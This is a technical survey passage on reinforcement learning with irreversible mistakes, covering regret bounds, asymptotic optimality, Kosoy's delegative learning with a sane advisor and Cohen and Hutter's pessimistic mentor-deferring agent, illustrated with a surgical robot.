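Without resets, small risks accumulate, as the chance of infection does in the suture example. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without resets, gives the probability of survival as the product of 1 minus the risk at each step. The paper concludes that permanent failure is inevitable whenever hazards are not completely avoidable. This is true if the risk is constant, but not if it falls fast enough. For example, if the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1)², the robot has an even chance of surviving forever.

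A common way for a robot to learn from its own data which actions are irreversible is to train a classifier to tell whether two successive states are in the right order in time, on the idea that an irreversible step looks wrong when played backwards. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that this method can fail once an object has fallen out of the robot's reach, because the object lies still and a film of it looks the same in both directions.

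### Every state reachable from every other

The other standard assumption is that the learner can always return to a state it has left. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard this is by the diameter D. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other fastest on average, and the diameter is the longest of these average times. An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating.

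Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies the optimism described in the bandit section to whole environments. It keeps confidence ranges for every reward and transition probability, which define a set of plausible MDPs. It then finds the plausible MDP whose best policy earns the most reward and follows that policy. It recalculates whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles. The proof of the regret bound has four steps.

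1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true MDP is always in the plausible set, so the average reward that UCRL2 expects is at least the best one really achievable.
2. The regret is therefore at most the difference between what UCRL2 expects and what it earns. That difference comes from errors in its estimates.
3. An error in a transition probability costs at most D times its size. The learner can get from any state to any better one in D steps on average, and it misses at most 1 unit per step on the way.
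4. The errors shrink like 1/√n after n visits, and adding them up over all visits gives a total that grows like √T.

With S states and A actions, the result is

Regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

Suppose instead that the robot can escape from Hell. With two states and two actions, its best action in the bad state lets it escape with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, so the diameter is 1,000. The regret bound is informative only once it falls below T. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 2.7 × 10¹¹ steps, or more than 8,500 years at one step per second. A stricter δ raises the number to about 3 × 10¹¹ steps.

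Much of this, but not all, comes from a loose proof. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some MDP, provided there are at least ten states and ten actions and D and T are large enough. With ten states, ten actions, D = 1,000 and a billion steps, this lower bound is 150,000. A finite diameter also helps little over a short horizon. If a robot enters the bad state on the first of 100 steps, and finding the exit takes 1,000 steps on average, it has a 91% chance of still being there at the end.

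Later work, described in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026), tightened the bound by replacing D with the span, the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make. The best possible rate is √(span × SAT), but an algorithm reaches it only after a number of steps called the "burn-in". For a practical algorithm from 2024, the burn-in was span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ steps, or 10⁴⁸ in the example, where the span is about 1,000. Zamir and colleagues reduce it to span² × S³ × A, or 16 million steps before constants and logarithms. If the learner knows the span in advance, span × S³ × A, or 16,000 steps, is enough. They prove that some such penalty for not knowing the span is unavoidable. Knowing how much reward its worst mistake can lose therefore helps a learner a great deal, even if it does not know which action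 is the mistake.

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) determines the optimal regret for a fixed communicating MDP as the horizon T goes to infinity, as Lai and Robbins did for bandits. The regret grows like a constant times ln T, where the constant depends on the MDP, and one algorithm achieves it in all communicating MDPs.

### "Non-communicating" does not mean traps

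*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents TUCRL, an algorithm for "any finite" MDP that needs no prior knowledge and has regret growing like √T. Taken at face value, this contradicts the proof about the two doors.

TUCRL solves a different problem. Designers often describe an environment with states that can never occur. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination are unreachable. UCRL2 assumes the best about states it has never visited, so it keeps trying to reach them, and its regret grows linearly. TUCRL stops considering a transition to an unvisited state once it has tried the action more than about √(T/(SA)) times without the transition occurring, where T is the number of steps so far, S the number of states and A the number of actions.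 With two states and two actions, that is 500 attempts after a million steps. The limit rises over time, so TUCRL occasionally tries again.

The theorem assumes that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Hell may exist only if the robot cannot enter it. The two doors violate this assumption at the first step, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Fruit and colleagues also show that the mere possibility of a better state can increase regret. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step at its usual task and nothing while it tries a door that opens with probability ε. Behind the door, every step gives a reward of 1. If ε is 0, the door never opens. They prove that no algorithm can both have logarithmic regret when ε is 0 and, when ε is positive, get through the door in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. A learner that tries the door only about ln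 T times in T steps needs about e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to open a door with ε = 0.001. One that tries about √T times needs about a million steps, ignoring constants, but its regret grows as √T if the door never opens.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies controllers that must do well in the worst of a set of possible environments. It shows that any policy with sublinear regret in all of them is optimal by this worst-case standard. It also constructs a case in which every policy has linear regret. It obtains sublinear regret by assuming weak communication, meaning that the learner can move between all states except some that it eventually leaves under every policy.

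Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, allow traps. Their method needs to know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or rewards. It uses this map to divide the environment into regions within which every mistake is reversible, learns the best behaviour in each region, and works out which region is best to settle in. They prove that it finds an optimal policy in finite time, but this guarantee does not limit what happens during learning. A single run may not visit every region, so the method may need several runs or a simulator. For the two doors, the map is the same in both twins, and the method has to send one robot through each door.

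### Prior knowledge of what is safe

Designers can also tell the learner what to avoid. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, which has a cost as well as a reward and limits how much cost a policy may incur. Plaut and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the learner knows the exact constraint and thus which actions are catastrophic. In the other, the learner knows one completely safe policy and is reset periodically.

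The exact constraint solves the two-door problem, but only because it contains the answer. Kosoy doubts that people can supply such a constraint for real tasks, since what they know about danger is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. A safe policy is easier to obtain, but it is not enough without resets. The robot with the familiar technique had a safe policy, and its regret was still T/4 in one of the two environments. The theory of learning under constraints also relies on reachability. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the regret bounds under weak communication, but notes that a key step of its argument may fail in multichain MDPs.

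A mentor who knows which door is which solves the example with a single query.

### Regret on the learner's own path

Some results need no assumption about traps because they measure regret along the learner's own path, which leaves out the lasting loss from falling into a trap. Zamir and colleagues study one such measure, the γ-regret, which Liu and Su introduced in 2021. At each step, it compares the learner's reward with the discounted average reward per step that the best policy could earn from the learner's current state.

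For the two doors with γ = 0.99, the best policy's discounted average from the start is 0.99. The first step earns 0, so every learner begins with a γ-regret of 0.99. Later steps add nothing to it, because the learner then earns the best average available from where it is, which is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. The γ-regret is therefore 0.99 whichever door the robot takes, while the ordinary regret over 10,000 steps is 0 if the door leads to Heaven and 9,999 if it leads to Hell.

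γ-regret is still useful, because Zamir and colleagues show that where the learner can recover from its mistakes, a bound on γ-regret yields an optimal bound on ordinary regret. It is misleading only when presented as a guarantee for an environment with traps. Episodic results can also conceal the harm done by traps. Kosoy describes a definition of regret that counts, in each episode, only how much better the learner could have done from that point on, and takes the damage from earlier episodes as given.

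### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use a related standard without a running total, which requires only that the agent eventually behave as well as possible. After each history, they compare the agent's discounted future reward with that of the best policy from the same point. If the difference goes to zero in every environment of a class, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. If only the average difference over time goes to zero, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal and may keep making serious mistakes, though ever more rarely.

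An agent in Hell meets both standards, since no policy does better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and call it an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

Even so, the standard is hard to meet in the class of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. Suppose one action, "up", always earns 0.5 and "down" earns 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing long runs of "down". In a twin environment, a long enough run of "down" after that time unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds this out, so its value stays at least 0.25 below the best. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no strongly optimal agent exists for any computable discount function, but their argument covers only agents that choose each action by a fixed rule, without randomness. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal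 Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves this agent strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

### Agents that try everything

A year later, the same three researchers proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) that if an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. This applies even to the agent's own destruction.

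An event is accessible if there is a recognisable, recurring situation in which some fixed k-step plan would cause the event with at least some probability ε. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects in the true environment do not approach the maximum reward forever.

Suppose the agent carries out some plan, such as driving off a bridge, only five times in its infinite life, although the opportunity keeps recurring. The proof again uses a twin environment, which is identical until the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments. In the twin, perfect reward is always one attempt away, but the agent earns less because the true environment isn't a Heaven. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the twin, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules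 out any other finite number, so the agent must carry out every plan infinitely often. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

The agent is either destroyed or eventually loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a similar result about opportunities that arise in a fixed fraction of all steps.

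Asymptotic optimality asks for much less than sublinear regret, since it forgives all past losses, and it still leads agents into traps.

The theorem has limits that matter for a surgical robot. It covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment, however bizarre. If a robot's designers have ruled out environments where the sixth drive off the bridge leads to paradise, the robot has no reason to try it. The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction might come long after the robot is retired. Incapacitation is also not always a loss, since a chess program plays no worse for being unable to destroy itself.

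The obvious way around the problem is to give up asymptotic optimality, which a Bayesian agent does by default. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second has a prior probability of one half of always earning 0, and otherwise earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, testing the second action at the start is worthwhile, since its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing. If a test at step 100 fails, the probability that the second action will ever earn 1 is only 1 in 103. Another test then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tests again, and with probability 1 in 103 it misses out on a reward of 1 forever.

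## Handing doubtful actions to an advisor in a small Markov decision process

A Bayesian learner that works alone may still enter a trap or permanently give up on a better technique. In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, a person acts in the learner's place whenever the learner is in doubt. Clouse had called this arrangement "ask for help" in a 1997 technical report, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, announced it in *New paper* (2019) ahead of a workshop on safe machine learning.

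### What the learner knows at the start

The environment has finitely many states and actions. The learner knows the reward of each state, but not where its actions lead or how the advisor behaves. It has a list of N hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and starts by giving each the same probability. Each hypothesis gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the probability that the advisor would take each action in each state.

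In each round, the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the learner sees that action and the next state. The process runs forever with discount factor γ, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy multiplies the total reward by 1 − γ, so regret lies between 0 and 1. A normalized regret of 0.1 means the learner loses a tenth of the largest total reward possible in any environment. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, and the advisor may perform much worse than that policy.

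### The sane advisor

An advisor is "ε-sane" if two things are true in every state.

- The advisor takes only actions that preserve long-run value. After any of them, a learner that played perfectly from then on could still earn as high an average reward as before.
- With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is best for a sufficiently patient learner.

An advisor needs little skill to be ε-sane. A surgeon who picks at random among ten safe techniques, one of which is the best, is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. She doesn't have to be able to explain her choices, but she must never enter a trap, in any state, even by accident.

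### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm adds a safety check to posterior sampling, a standard method in which a learner draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true.

1. At the start of every interval of L rounds, the learner draws a hypothesis.
2. In each round, it looks up the action that the best policy for that hypothesis takes in the present state.
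3. If every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking this action here, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the next state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If the hypothesis it drew is among them, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates if there is none.

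The check in step 3 uses only the learner's models of the advisor, so the advisor acts only when an action fails the check. The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action the advisor might take under some hypothesis is not a trap under that hypothesis. An action that passes under every surviving hypothesis is therefore safe in the real environment, as long as the learner has not discarded the true hypothesis.

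Kosoy's own trap example, together with its twin, makes the shortest test case.

| Hypothesis | Action *a* | Action *b* | A sane advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | earns 1 | trap | always takes *a* |
| 2 | trap | earns 1 | always takes *b* |

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true but the learner draws hypothesis 2, so the recommended action is *b*. The advisor would never take *b* under hypothesis 1, so the learner delegates. The advisor takes *a*, which has probability 0 under hypothesis 2, and Bayes' rule eliminates that hypothesis. From the second round on, *a* passes the check and the learner takes it. If the learner had drawn hypothesis 1, it would also have delegated, because the advisor would never take *a* under hypothesis 2. Either way, it delegates once and loses no reward. Without the advisor, every learner has a normalized regret of at least about one half in one of the two environments.

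### Why the learner can do better than its advisor

The surgical robot now has three techniques. The familiar one earns 0.5 per operation under both hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, technique X earns 1 and technique Y permanently closes the hospital. Under hypothesis 2, X and Y are swapped. The surgeon knows which of X and Y is safe, but out of habit she uses it in only one operation in ten and the familiar technique in the rest, so she earns 0.55 per operation on average.

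Whichever hypothesis the robot draws, the recommended technique fails the check and the robot delegates. The surgeon uses the familiar technique nine times in ten, and the robot learns nothing from this because she would do so equally often under either hypothesis. The first time she uses X, which takes ten delegations on average, the robot can rule out hypothesis 2. It then uses X every time and earns 1 per operation.

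Over 10,000 operations the robot's expected regret is about 4.5, from the nine or so delegations that ended in the familiar technique. A robot that delegated every time would have a regret of 4,500. Always delegating is safe, but its normalized regret stays at 0.45 for any horizon. Kosoy makes the same point with a bandit, which has no traps. Even an advisor who pulls arms at random is therefore sane, but a learner that always delegates to that advisor never improves.

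The robot can outperform the surgeon only by doing every time what she does occasionally. Kosoy's definition of a sane advisor requires that she sometimes take the best action. If a new technique is better than the old one and the surgeon never uses it, she is not sane in this sense, and the theorem does not apply. An advisor who has never tried the new technique therefore can't help the hospital that had to choose between it and a familiar one.

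### Calculated risks

Discarding hypotheses in step 5 is dangerous because the learner might discard the true one. But a learner that kept every hypothesis might have to delegate forever, because evidence usually makes a false hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. Under step 3, a single remaining hypothesis, however improbable, is enough to force a delegation.

Suppose two hypotheses disagree about whether a certain cut is a trap, and otherwise differ only in that a suture holds 50% of the time under one and 60% under the other. If the true rate is 50%, it takes about 340 uses of the suture to bring the probability of the false hypothesis from one half to below 0.001. The learner then stops delegating the cut if η = 0.001, but if η = 0 it keeps delegating unless the advisor happens to reveal whether the cut is a trap.

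Each time the learner discards a hypothesis, the probability that the hypothesis is true is below η. The learner can discard at most N − 1 hypotheses, so the probability that it ever discards the true one, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1). If it does, the guarantee no longer holds and the robot may enter a trap.

### The bound and where each part comes from

The number of states does not appear in Kosoy's main theorem. The bound depends on the number of hypotheses N, the number of actions A, the advisor's ε, the effective horizon H, the learner's two settings η and L, and a quantity t that measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost. If a wrong turn loses 5 units of reward before the learner is back on course, t is about 5. (Formally, t is the steepest rate at which the normalized value of any state changes with the discount factor, averaged over the hypotheses.) The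 bound is

average regret ≤ C × (ηN + t/L + √(L ln N / (Hη)) + (L ln N / (Hη²)) × (1/ε + A)),

where C is a constant that Kosoy does not work out and the average is over the hypotheses. Each term pays for one way of losing reward. The last column gives its size for 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1, η = 0.001, L = 200 and H = 5.5 × 10¹¹.

| How the learner loses reward | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
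| It discards the true hypothesis | ηN | 0.010 |
| Recoverable mistakes leave it badly placed at the end of an interval | t/L | 0.005 |
| It follows a false hypothesis | √(L ln N / (Hη)) | 0.001 |
| It delegates | (L ln N / (Hη²)) × (1/ε + A) | 0.010 |

The term t/L accounts for the reward lost when the learner ends an interval in a slightly worse state. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, neither the learner nor the advisor enters a trap, so at the end of each interval the learner can still earn the full long-run average. The only loss that carries over comes from recovering from that state, and it is at most about t. About H/L intervals matter before discounting makes the rest negligible, so these losses add up to at most about t/L on the normalized scale.

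The two terms that contain ln N come from a bound on information. The learner's initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true is ln N (2.3 for ten hypotheses), so it can gain at most that much information in total. When the learner delegates because an action failed the check, some surviving hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking that action, while the hypothesis the learner drew gives a chance above ε. Both hypotheses have probability at least η. Seeing what the advisor does therefore gives the learner information of at least order ηε on average, so it can delegate for this reason only about ln N/(ηε) times.

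The same limit applies to false hypotheses. If following a false hypothesis earns less than following the true one, the rewards differ from what at least one of them predicts, and the learner gains information from the difference. If the rewards do not differ, following the false hypothesis adds no regret. A learner can therefore hold a false hypothesis indefinitely, but it cannot keep losing reward because of it.

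The argument requires the learner's probabilities to be exact, but discarding hypotheses makes them inexact. Kosoy therefore first proves the result for an imaginary learner that is told the true hypothesis at the moment when the real learner would have discarded it. The two learners behave identically until then, so their regrets differ by at most about ηN.

### Numbers for ten hypotheses

The designers choose η and L. Lowering η reduces the risk of discarding the truth but means more delegations, and lengthening L dilutes the cost of recoverable mistakes but makes each false hypothesis last longer. The best compromise makes η shrink like H^(−1/4) and L grow like H^(1/4). With those choices, Kosoy's corollary bounds the normalized regret for every hypothesis, including the worst, by

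C × Ξ / H^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4).

The total regret thus grows like H^(3/4), which is sublinear, and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the learner delegates about 10 times as many actions.

For the example in the table, Ξ is about 86. With C = 1, normalized regret falls below 0.1 only when H^(1/4) exceeds 862, which requires an effective horizon of about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or 17,500 years at one decision per second. C is probably larger than 1, which would make the required horizon even longer. The four terms in the table add up to 0.026 on average over ten hypotheses, which allows 0.26 for the worst one, so the corollary's constant must be more than twice the theorem's.

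The bound on delegations is far more encouraging. With these settings, an explicit constant from one step of Kosoy's proof limits delegations to at most about 61,000 on average, provided the true hypothesis survives. At one decision per second, the advisor would work for at most about 17 hours on average out of the 17,500 years.

The N⁶ factor accounts for most of the horizon. Going from 10 hypotheses to 20 multiplies the required horizon by about 83. The power is this high partly because the guarantee covers the worst hypothesis. If the hospital accepted an average regret of 0.1 over the ten hypotheses, the same formula would give a horizon of about 55 million steps. The loss from a recoverable mistake matters less, since the horizon grows only in proportion to t + 1, but a robot that loses 1,000 units of reward with each such mistake still needs a horizon 500 times as long as one that loses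 a single unit.

The learner needed one delegation in one of the small examples and ten in the other. The bound is much larger because it has to cover lists of hypotheses that differ only slightly, and because each step of the proof allows for its own worst case.

Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's regret bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but the bound in the theorem depends instead on the number of hypotheses, which can be much larger. Suppose an environment has ten states and two actions, and each of the 20 state-action pairs can lead to one of two states. A list of every possibility then has 2²⁰, or about a million, hypotheses, even before it allows for uncertainty about the advisor. With the other numbers unchanged, the required horizon is about 4 × 10⁴² steps. The theorem is best suited to problems where experts have already narrowed the possibilities to a handful.

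The learner also has to update the probability of every hypothesis in every round. Plaut and colleagues object that this Bayesian calculation is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses.

### What a finite list of states makes easy

Part of the result would be easy to get without this machinery. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner with finitely many states and a long enough horizon can eventually ask for help in every state. If the surgeon always does the same thing in the same state, the robot can ask once per state, record her answer and repeat it. With 100 states, it asks at most 100 times and has no regret relative to her. If her choices vary but she is sane, copying any action she has taken in that state is still safe.

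Kosoy's theorem goes further because the learner approaches the best possible policy, even with an advisor who may take the best action only one time in ten. Much of the difficulty is finding out which of the advisor's safe actions is the good one. In an infinite state space, the robot never sees the same state twice, so the notebook is useless. A later section covers that case.

### Slips, deaths and missing hypotheses

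Step 3 checks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is zero, so an action with probability one in 10,000 passes just as one with probability one in two does. Suppose the surgeon cuts the wrong vessel once in 10,000 operations, through fatigue. She is then not sane, so the guarantee no longer applies. A hypothesis that models her accurately also gives that cut a positive probability, so the robot treats it as safe. If the cut is wrongly optimal under some surviving hypothesis, the robot will make it every time that hypothesis comes up, which could be far more often than the surgeon does.

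A threshold above zero would help with slips, but it would also exclude good actions that the surgeon rarely takes. The theorem would need a new assumption about how slips differ from rare good actions.

Kosoy's paper calls the assumptions about the advisor relatively mild, but *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), which gives an earlier version of the theorem, describes the requirement on the advisor as still unrealistic for humans. The requirement also made the theory unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid all of them.

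The definition of a trap can also exclude a patient's death in surgery. An action is a trap only if it permanently lowers the achievable average reward. If a death earns 0 for that operation and the next patient arrives as usual, the achievable average is unchanged, so a surgeon who regularly kills patients can still count as sane. The regret bound counts each death only as an ordinary loss of one unit, and the total may grow like H^(3/4). To make a death count as irreparable, the designers would have to define the reward so that it stays lower after one. The advisor would then have to be someone who never causes a death.

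The theorem also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, so it guarantees nothing if the real hospital matches none of the ten. In that case, Bayes' rule still concentrates the probability on whichever hypothesis fits best, the others drop below η, and the robot acts alone.

Finally, the designers have to fix the horizon in advance, since η and L depend on it. Kosoy notes that the algorithm is therefore not "anytime". If η were the same for every horizon, the risk of discarding the true hypothesis would stay the same however long the robot ran, and a fixed chance of entering a trap means linear regret. Choosing η based on the horizon makes that risk shrink as the horizon grows. In the ten-hypothesis example, the risk is at most 0.9% on average and at most 9% in the worst case.

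### Earlier versions and the limits of the idea

The sane-advisor assumption relaxes an earlier one. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) requires the advisor's most likely action always to be the best one. In the three-technique example, the surgeon who prefers the familiar technique would violate that requirement but satisfy Kosoy's later one. In the 2017 paper, the advisor knows both the environment and the reward, and the learner knows neither. Total regret grows like H^(2/3), which is better than H^(3/4), and the result does not require a Markov decision process.

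The 2017 version of the theorem also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable. A surgeon whose monitors show false readings might be in one. The regret still grows like H^(3/4) if the advisor never leaves the uncorrupt states and there is always a nearly optimal action that is certain to keep the agent in them. So corruption acts as another kind of trap, which the advisor has to know how to avoid.

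In a comment on that post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which every state stays reachable, because the proof discards all states unreachable from the starting state. That would exclude traps, which the theorem is meant to handle. But a state that can be reached from the start may still be impossible to leave. In Kosoy's trap example, the learner can reach both states but cannot leave the second, so the proof discards neither and the trap remains.

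*Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments*, from the same line of work, shows a more damaging limit. It constructs two environments, outside the class of finite MDPs, that no learner can master with the help of a merely sane advisor. Both have three actions, and once the learner takes action *c*, its later actions have no effect.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the learner earns nothing until it takes *c*, and that its reward in each later round is the share of its earlier actions that were correct. In one environment *a* is correct and in the other *b* is. No single wrong choice is a trap, since the learner can outweigh it with enough correct ones later. An advisor who chooses between *a* and *b* at random is therefore safe and takes a good action half the time, but its choices don't reveal which environment the learner is in. The learner gets no other evidence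 until it takes *c*, when it can no longer change its record. In one of the two environments it loses at least half the reward.

The advisor's errors are individually harmless here, but they add up. They can't add up this way in a finite MDP, which has too few states to record everything the learner has done. The post considers a stronger condition on the advisor, which would also exclude small losses far away in time, but concludes that it might be too strict.

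### Rollouts in place of advice

A learner can get information from an outside source that doesn't know what is safe. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the learner can specify a policy and request a rollout, a trial run that shows which states the policy leads to. In the two-door example, the learner could request a rollout of "go left" to see the room behind the left door without entering it.

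Their algorithm requests rollouts only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call its "active regret" grows like √T, and the total number of rollout steps grows only like ln T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these rates give a regret of 1,000 and 14 rollout steps, while Kosoy's give a regret of about 31,600 and 32 delegations. In small grid worlds, their algorithm also did better than R-Max and UCRL, which explore optimistically and cannot ask for help.

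Their bound contains a parameter, γ* (unrelated to the discount factor), that depends on the environment. Plaut and colleagues explain that it roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and that it makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore weakest where mistakes are most serious. Kosoy's bound has no such parameter because the advisor never enters a trap, so the severity of the trap doesn't matter. The bound depends instead on t, the loss from mistakes that the learner can repair.

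To predict the effects of a cut with rollouts, a surgical robot also needs a copy of the patient or a simulator that is accurate for that patient. Kosoy's case for an advisor starts from tasks where no such simulator exists. For those tasks, a surgeon who knows what not to do, even if she sometimes makes mistakes, is easier to find than a second copy of the patient.

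## A pessimistic Bayesian agent that defers to its mentor

Kosoy's theorem covers only finite Markov decision processes, and outside them even a sane advisor may not help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the next observation depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent may never meet the same state twice. The mentor need not be sane and can be any policy on a possibly infinite list that the agent starts with. Instead of a regret bound, they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

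### How the agent decides

A world-model gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The agent starts with a list of world-models that includes the true one, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts. Value here means discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
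3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. That figure is the pessimistic value.

This is the lower-confidence-bound rule from the bandit section, applied to world models instead of arms. Raising β adds less likely models to the set, which makes the agent more cautious.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current probabilities, then calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. It adds a random positive amount, such as a uniform draw between 0 and 2, to the pessimistic value. If the mentor's estimated reward exceeds this sum, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is exactly 0, which means that every option might be ruinous. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so only the agent's false models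 allow zero reward, and the agent defers for this second reason only finitely many times.

### Two models and a trap

Suppose the surgical robot can use a familiar technique, which earns 0.5 per operation, or an untried one. Under model A, which has a prior probability of 0.99, the untried technique earns 1 every time. Under model B, it closes the hospital and earns 0 forever.

With β = 0.95, the belief in model A is enough by itself, so the robot tries the new technique at once. With β at 0.99 or above, the set includes both models, so the lowest value of the new technique is 0 and the robot keeps to the familiar one.

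After that, the robot's behavior depends on the surgeon. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that she always uses the new technique and that she never does. About half the time, it draws model A together with the surgeon who always uses the new technique, and her value is then 1. The random amount is below 0.5 in a quarter of draws, so the robot defers in about one operation in eight. If she does use the new technique, the first query earns 1, which refutes model B, and the robot uses the new technique from then on. If she uses the familiar one, the robot learns this from its first query and never asks again. It earns 0.5 from then on, even though it considers the new technique 99% likely to be twice as good.

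In Kosoy's trap, one of two techniques earns 1 and the other earns 0 forever, and the robot gives each technique a probability of one half of being the safe one. With β at 0.5 or more, both techniques have a pessimistic value of 0, so the robot defers under the zero rule. The surgeon uses the safe technique, the reward of 1 rules out the wrong model, and the robot works alone after a single query. Kosoy's learner also needed one query, but it learned from the advisor's choice. This robot learns only from the result, because it keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor. It therefore doesn't treat the surgeon's avoidance of a technique as evidence of danger.

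Suppose the trap earns 0.1 per step instead of 0. Both pessimistic values rise to 0.1, so the zero rule no longer applies and only the random comparison can trigger a query. If the robot is equally unsure which technique she uses, it defers with probability 0.225. Otherwise it picks a technique itself. Its overall chance of entering the trap, averaged over the two possibilities, is 39%. The robot is protected from a real trap only if its list also contains imaginary worlds that are worse than the real one.

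### Matching the mentor in the long run

With probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the mentor's value or exceeds that value, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to 0.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor is better by some fixed margin infinitely often. At those times the agent's probability of deferring stays above some positive level, and it sometimes defers for many steps in a row, so it learns what the mentor's next *k* steps lead to. If those steps brought more reward, the pessimistic policy would already include them. The mentor's advantage must therefore come from rewards more than *k* steps away. This holds for every *k*, but discounting makes distant rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99, an advantage of 0.07 becomes impossible once *k* reaches about 349.

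Neither result gives a rate of convergence. For example, a query probability of 1/ln t goes to 0 but still produces about 79,000 queries in the first million steps. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody had found finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, and that traps make regret bounds impossible there.

Both results also concern the agent's performance from whatever situation it has reached, as asymptotic optimality does. They hold for every β between 0 and 1, including 0.5, which offers hardly any protection. An agent with that setting can walk through the wrong one of two doors and still satisfy them. Only the next theorem supports the claim that the agent is safe.

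### A twin world in which reward ends

An event, in this theory, is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens when the agent's history, including the action just chosen, belongs to the set. "The robot cuts the aorta" is an example. The theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

that the agent never takes the action that makes the event happen for the first time. If the event ever happens, the mentor did it. Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c measures how readily the agent imagines that the event is disastrous. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. The agent's list only has to include every world that a program can simulate within some limit on time and memory, and a program within a related limit must be able to check whether the event has happened.

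The proof uses a twin of the true world, which is identical until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards.

1. Until the event happens, the twin and the true world make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. If the twin started with c times the probability of the true world, it still has c times that probability.
2. The probability of the true world rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. (One divided by this probability behaves like the price of a fair bet. If it grew k-fold more often than that, a gambler could profit on average by buying it at the start.)
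3. The models outside the agent's set hold less than 1 − β of its belief in total, so the twin is in the set as long as its own probability is at least that large.
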